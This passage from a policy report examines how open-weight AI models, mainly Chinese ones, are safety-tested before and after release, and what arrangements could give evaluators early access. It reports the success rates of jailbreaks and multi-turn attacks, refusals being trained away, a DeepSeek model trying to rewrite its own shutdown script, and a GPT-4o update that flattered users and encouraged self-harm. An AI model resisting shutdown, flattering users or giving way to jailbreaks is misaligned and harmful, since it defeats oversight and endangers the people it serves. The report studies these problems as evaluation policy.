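| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3 | 25.9 | 1.7 |

In its summary, Cisco describes attacks made through conversation as 2 to 10 times as effective as single requests, but its figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5, which is still a large difference. A buyer who looked only at single requests would think Phi-4 much safer than Gemma, but in conversation attackers succeeded against Phi-4 twice as often as against Gemma.

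The exact ranking is less reliable. Cisco reports 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 each if it divided them evenly. That gives a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points, too wide to separate Phi-4 from GLM-4.5-Air. An old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both ran the attacks and judged whether they had worked. Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's result to Google's attention to safety, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model and may sometimes have lacked the ability to give harmful help.

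Cisco has a commercial interest in alarming results, since it ran the tests with its own product, AI Validation, and recommends that companies consider buying "advanced AI security solutions". The numbers may still be right, and Chang and colleagues note that their result for gpt-oss is close to OpenAI's own. But they chose the single requests from a private database, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. They also tested no closed models, so the study can't show that open-weight models are easier to manipulate.

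The results were late for anyone choosing among these models. DeepSeek V3.1, the newest, had been public for at least ten weeks. Mistral Large 2 was more than a year old, and Mistral released its successor the following month.

### FAR.AI's tests of safeguards

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 days after the model's release. V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With any of three simple jailbreaks, it complied 98 to 100 percent of the time and remained nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and coding as without them.

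One of the jailbreaks had already circulated on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2. It worked on V4 Pro without any changes.

In November, five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported much the same pattern in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model gave harmful help for 0.3 percent of direct requests and up to 99.4 percent of requests that used an attack.

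Skilled attackers can train a model's refusals away, so FAR.AI's findings matter more for people without those skills and for companies whose customers might try to manipulate a chatbot. The charity Tech Against Terrorism included the kind of model a skilled attacker would have in its pilot benchmark, which is described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. These "abliterated" models, whose refusals someone had already edited out, had almost no guardrails left.

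### What published weights allow

An evaluator with the weights can fine-tune a model in any way an attacker could. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used these services to undo safeguards. But those developers decide what training to permit and can end the service.

The weights also let researchers examine the calculations inside the model, for example to follow up on what Apollo found in Muse Spark. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a release that made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

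Downloaded weights don't change, so a second team can test the same model years later. The developer of a closed model may update or retire it before anyone can check a disputed result. Repeating a test also requires the original evaluators to share their methods, and Casper and colleagues argue that open weights need to come with open research and open evaluations. METR has published its analysis code and some transcripts but keeps most of its tasks private.

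Evaluators can also publish without the developer's consent. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review, but it needed no approval from DeepSeek. It could also run its private tasks through an outside hosting company without showing them to DeepSeek. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR looks for a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data.

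But METR, Cisco, FAR.AI and Agarwal mostly sent the models prompts and read the output, as a customer would. FAR.AI tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service. None of their studies described here included worst-case fine-tuning like OpenAI's.

Cost is probably one reason. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and Moonshot's official weights use about half a byte for each:

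2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

Holding that in memory takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one. Fine-tuning needs considerably more. A small group can instead pay a hosting company for each prompt, but it usually loses the deeper access that made the weights valuable and depends on the host's reliability. METR had to discard about 3 percent of its R1 runs because of unstable services.

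### What evaluators still can't see

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that a model's training data can remain opaque even when its weights are open. Evaluators then can't easily tell whether the model solved a public test or memorized the answers, and they can confirm that the developer removed dangerous material only by testing the model for knowledge of it.

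Cisco's study shows how relying on published material limits what evaluators can conclude. Chang and colleagues suggest that models did worse in conversation when their developers had put capability ahead of safety. They inferred those priorities largely from technical reports, and noted that the reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security. But a developer may do safety work without writing about it, and its unpublished test results might show what it prioritized.

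Developers also save many versions of a model during training and usually publish only one or two. With the unpublished versions, an evaluator could see when a worrying behaviour first appeared, for example whether a model began to recognise tests before or after its safety training. METR could compare R1 with R1-0528 because DeepSeek had published both, but it couldn't examine the versions in between.

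### Do many testers make early access unnecessary?

The table shows how long these evaluators took to publish. For the two Kimi models, it counts from the day the weights came out.

| Evaluator | Model | Days until results | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | DeepSeek V3 | 48 | Autonomous tasks |
| METR | DeepSeek R1 | 44 | Autonomous tasks |
| METR | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 30 | Autonomous tasks |
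| Cisco | DeepSeek V3.1 | At least 72 | Jailbreaks |
| FAR.AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17 | Jailbreaks |
| Anzen Research | Kimi K3 | 14 | Broad behaviour audit |
| FAR.AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | Jailbreaks |

Independent evaluators can be faster than governments. METR published its R1 results almost seven months before CAISI did. But even FAR.AI's results, which took five days, came too late to affect the release of the weights, and its quick tests answered a fairly narrow question.

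General capability scores come out much sooner than safety results, so people deciding whether to adopt a new model often have those scores weeks before they know how it behaves under attack. For example, scaling01 reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's main index after one day of testing.

Many more people could test a model than actually do. The three leading open-weight models came out within a week of each other in late April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). METR says it usually needs at least one to two weeks for one time-horizon measurement and can't promise to cover every important model. It added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to its public list in November 2025, but had added no other Chinese model by early May 2026.

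These evaluators also left some of the most serious risks largely unexamined. FAR.AI showed that V4 Pro would give detailed answers about weapons, but it did not show whether a novice could use those answers to build one.

There is no public sign that any of these findings led a developer to change or withdraw a model. The best hope is that they improve the next version, but DeepSeek released V4 Pro with a weakness that people had already publicised in V3.2. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, but attributed that decision to its own measurements.

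Outside scrutiny has worked better on a closed model. Casper and colleagues write that after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, external evaluators found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version.

Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model can also help attackers, because nobody can repair the copies already in use. FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about flaws they can fix and to share unfixable ones more widely, so that companies and policymakers can respond. That is reasonable when the flaw is already well known, as the V3.2 jailbreak was. When the flaw is new, evaluators have to choose between warning users and keeping a working attack private. They could often avoid that choice if they found the flaw before release.

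The case for relying on public testing is fairly good for a model much less capable than those already available, because finding a problem late does limited harm and researchers gain a model they can study freely. The case is weaker for a model that gives attackers something new, because defenders most need the results in the first weeks after release.

Evaluators could catch some of these problems with only brief early access. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would need about three and a half hours in total to prepare all three attacks on V4 Pro. With a day of early access, an evaluator could probably have found the same weaknesses in time for DeepSeek to delay the release and work on them.

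## Why Chinese developers have no such arrangement abroad, and what could create one

As of early December 2026, no Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, is publicly known to have given a foreign institute or evaluator early access to a model. Some may have done so confidentially, since governments and companies keep much of their testing private. But the tests of Chinese models that Western institutes have published used weights anyone could download or, for Kimi K3, a hosted service.

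An early-access arrangement would have improved even the K3 test. UK AISI and CAISI ran the American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but they mention no such version of K3.

The closest known case came in August, when Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. There is no public sign that a foreign government institute was among them.

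### What Z.ai promised in Seoul

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. Charnock and colleagues note that the commitments include external evaluations, but companies need only consider the results "as appropriate". The evaluations can come from independent evaluators, the company's home government or other bodies that government considers appropriate. Companies also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in their assessments.

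Z.ai's home government is China's, so the company could meet its commitment without showing a model to CAISI or UK AISI. American signatories likewise have no obligation under the commitment to the Chinese government.

### The review at home

Chinese developers face a compulsory review at home, but it mostly concerns the content chatbots show the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

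A national standard lists 31 risks for the assessment to cover, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

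A model can pass all of these tests and still be excellent at breaking into networks, because they check its answers with the refusals in place and do not measure what it could do for someone who had removed them.

The duty also applies to services, not weights. On a plain reading of the measures, a company that only uploads files for download is not offering a service to the Chinese public. In practice, the large developers usually run a chatbot on the same model, so the regulator will often have dealt with some version of it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, calls Chinese rules unusually well developed for services hosted in China, especially on political censorship and monitoring. Webster adds that the released weights also reflect some political controls, which fits what CAISI found in DeepSeek's models.

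Most of the known Chinese testing for weapons, hacking and loss of control happens outside this review. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI have published a risk framework, now in its second version, with "red lines" that no model should cross. In late November 2026, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It did so in 12 percent of tests with the provider's filters and 40 percent without them, and the higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the weights.

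China also has a counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. There is no public sign that developers have to give the association their models before release.

### DeepSeek's rules for its own weights

On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release weights. The company will approve hosted services and open weights separately, so a model approved for its app may not be approved for open release. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with those already available.

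| Tier | How the model compares in a given area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | An analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
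| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or ahead of them | Documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

Kimi K3 would probably have been an L2 model for hacking in July 2026, since it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models.

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its own service, which is an improvement on testing the app. But an attacker can remove other safeguards too, and neither ChinaTechNews nor Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, mentions any attempt to train away refusals or to fine-tune the model for harm.

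DeepSeek's next model can also drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer if another company publishes a more dangerous one, a common problem with judging releases by their marginal risk. The red lines are meant to set a fixed limit, but ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical thresholds and has not promised to publish its full analysis.

Liu describes an ethics committee of at least seven people from DeepSeek's management and from teams such as safety, legal affairs and product. The committee will invite outside experts "when necessary". These could include a foreign evaluator, but DeepSeek has not promised to use one.

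### Beijing has not settled its own position

The Chinese government could stop these releases. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July 2026 that officials had discussed new export limits at meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and had also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts warned the same month that the rules might change soon.

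In a speech the same month, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which supporters of open weights liked to quote. Webster points out that Xi also called for ensuring "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a likelier trigger.

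Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But if Beijing does close off the best models, foreign evaluators will lose the chance to test them after release as well. They might then be able to examine the weights only through an agreement with the developer.

### Why a developer might refuse

Secrecy is the easiest reason a company could cite. China's Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body. CAISI is neither, so the rule may not apply, but a developer would be wise to ask its government first while that government is debating limits on foreign access.

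Developers of open-weight models have much less to protect, though. If Moonshot plans to publish its weights in two weeks, a leak by an evaluator would make them public at most two weeks early. Its training data and methods would still be sensitive, but an evaluator can test what the model can do without seeing them.

Chinese companies have better grounds to fear what Washington would do with the results. In January 2025 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, restricted what American companies can sell to Zhipu (now Z.ai) by putting it on the Entity List. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which cost American taxpayers billions to remove. The report includes an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. If Z.ai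 gave CAISI an unreleased model, it would be giving possible evidence to a department that has already restricted it.

But keeping models away from evaluators hasn't protected Chinese developers from restrictions or bad publicity. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* records that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned DeepSeek's app on government devices soon after R1 came out, because of how it handled data. CAISI later published its unflattering report on the weights without the company's help.

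CAISI's mission also makes cooperation awkward. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, quote CAISI's mandate, which includes assessing "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems" and looking for backdoors. A Chinese developer would therefore be submitting to an investigation, whereas an American one can approach CAISI as a partner. This is less of a problem for UK AISI, although it published its K3 findings jointly with CAISI, and hardly one for a non-profit such as METR.

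Chinese developers also have few of the commercial reasons that American companies have to work with CAISI, and their own incentives mostly favour publishing sooner. The House committees found that American companies adopt Chinese models for their low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, all of which a developer can offer without a foreign safety test. Webster adds that open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention from investors and talented staff, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve every user themselves.

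A developer also does not need to cooperate to get a good result. When CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking quite well, Z.ai got useful publicity from the US government without giving it anything. Early access would give the developer a chance to fix flaws before release, but this is useful only if the developer is prepared to delay. This lack of benefit and the fear of sanctions probably do more than secrecy to explain why Chinese developers have no such arrangement abroad.

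### Could the governments test each other's models?

In one possible trade, CAISI would test a Chinese model before its weights came out, and a Chinese institute would test an American one. The two countries have at least started talking about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither agreement appears to cover model testing.

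Trading early access would be easiest if both sides offered open-weight models. OpenAI is very unlikely to let a Chinese state laboratory examine its best closed model. But Meta could have given such a laboratory access to Muse Spark Open two weeks before publishing the weights, in return for equally early access to DeepSeek's next release.

Giving a government early access to a model is risky because the government might use the model as well as test it. A model that is unusually good at hacking is worth having two weeks before anyone else, and government testers often work closely with security agencies. CAISI's agreements let staff from other agencies take part. Neither government could easily check that the other had kept the model inside its testing institute.

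Even friendly governments can't count on access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### A neutral evaluator

An institute in a third country, or a non-profit that both sides trusted, might avoid some of these suspicions. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, is a precedent for cooperation. China nominated a member of its expert panel, a researcher from Concordia AI helped write it, and UK AISI helps run its secretariat. But the report summarises existing research, which requires far less trust than giving evaluators access to an unreleased model.

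A neutral evaluator would struggle most with testing for the gravest risks. To find out whether a model could really help someone build a biological weapon, testers may need secret information that governments share with very few outsiders. Without it, an evaluator could miss the danger. But if the US government provided that information, the evaluator would no longer look neutral to the Chinese government.

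Many useful tests don't require secrets, though. A neutral team could fine-tune a model on ordinary hacking exercises, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and give both governments the results. The team would need a lot of computing power and steady funding from sources other than the companies it tested.

### Testing without handing over the weights

Hurel and colleagues work out how a developer can let outsiders examine a model without losing control of it. They wrote the study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and drew on 39 experts. Google supported the project.

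The study rates how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. The ratings are expert judgements and cover only closed models and non-government evaluators. The last column of this table therefore goes beyond the study and covers what would happen to the same risks once a developer had published its weights.

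| What the evaluator can do | RUSI's rating for theft of the model | Other risks RUSI rates as high | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Medium | Jailbreaks | Anyone can do this |
| Read the weights and internal calculations | High | Accidental exposure | Anyone can do this |
| Change the weights | Medium | Tampering, jailbreaks, real-world misuse, access that outlasts the test | Anyone can do this to their own copy |
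| See the training data | Not rated | Copying the developer's methods, accidental exposure | Usually still secret |

A developer of closed models has to guard against theft for as long as the model is valuable. For an open-weight developer, most of that risk ends when it publishes the model, so a secure facility needs to protect the model for only a few weeks. The developer can also withhold its training data, the one item in the table that usually stays secret.

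Hurel and colleagues suggest several ways for a developer to keep control of its model during the test. Evaluators could work in a "no-export" environment, which stops them from taking the model away, or use a secure enclave, protected hardware that isolates the model from the rest of the machine. The developer could also log each session, screen the testers and give them accounts that expire automatically.

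This matters even to a company that likes open weights, as one of the study's examples shows. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. If evaluators found a Chinese model too dangerous to publish and someone then leaked their test copy, the evaluation would have caused the release it was meant to prevent.

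But a secure facility protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. If DeepSeek ran the machines, it might be able to read CAISI's private test questions, so CAISI would probably withhold its best ones. Enclaves could in principle hide each side's material from the other. But Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them widely, and the leading Chinese models are very large.

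### Agreed waiting periods

Developers could instead agree on a minimum hosted-only period, perhaps the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice. This needs no treaty or contract with a foreign government. Moonshot has already released two models this way, though it allowed only seven or eight working days. DeepSeek's policy makes a phased release possible for L2 models.

If a hosting partner outside China received Moonshot's weights early, it could run the model for evaluators and promise not to share their questions with Moonshot. Evaluators then wouldn't have to send their questions to China. Moonshot would still have to agree, but it would be dealing with a business partner rather than with CAISI.

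Competition makes such an agreement hard to keep. Three leading open-weight models came out within a week in April 2026. If one of their developers had promised to wait 20 working days, it would have seen two rivals release similar models while it waited. Every developer would want the others to wait, and none could punish one that broke the agreement.

### Conditions set by buyers

Buyers could give Chinese developers a reason to delay a release for testing. A government, bank or cloud company could decide to use a new open-weight model only if an approved evaluator had tested it before the weights came out. The EU can also demand access to some models by law, though it would struggle to enforce this against a company with no business in Europe.

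Chinese developers do have something to lose. The House committees found that they had begun trying to make money from users attracted by their free models, and a company that sells a hosted service has customers who can set terms. ChinaTechNews notes that organisations covered by rules such as the EU AI Act may still need independent testing before they use DeepSeek's weights in high-risk applications. These buyers could save money by insisting on one good test before release.

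A condition like this works only if passing the test opens a market. American agencies are unlikely to adopt DeepSeek's models however well they perform, so a promise from Washington would mean little to the company. Countries that want cheap models and have not ruled out Chinese ones have more to offer.

Even there, most people who download a model never sign a contract with its developer. A ministry that refuses to buy an untested model can still end up using it inside another company's software. Cloud companies could reach more of these users by applying the condition to every model they host, but they would lose customers to any competitor that offered the model on the day of its release.
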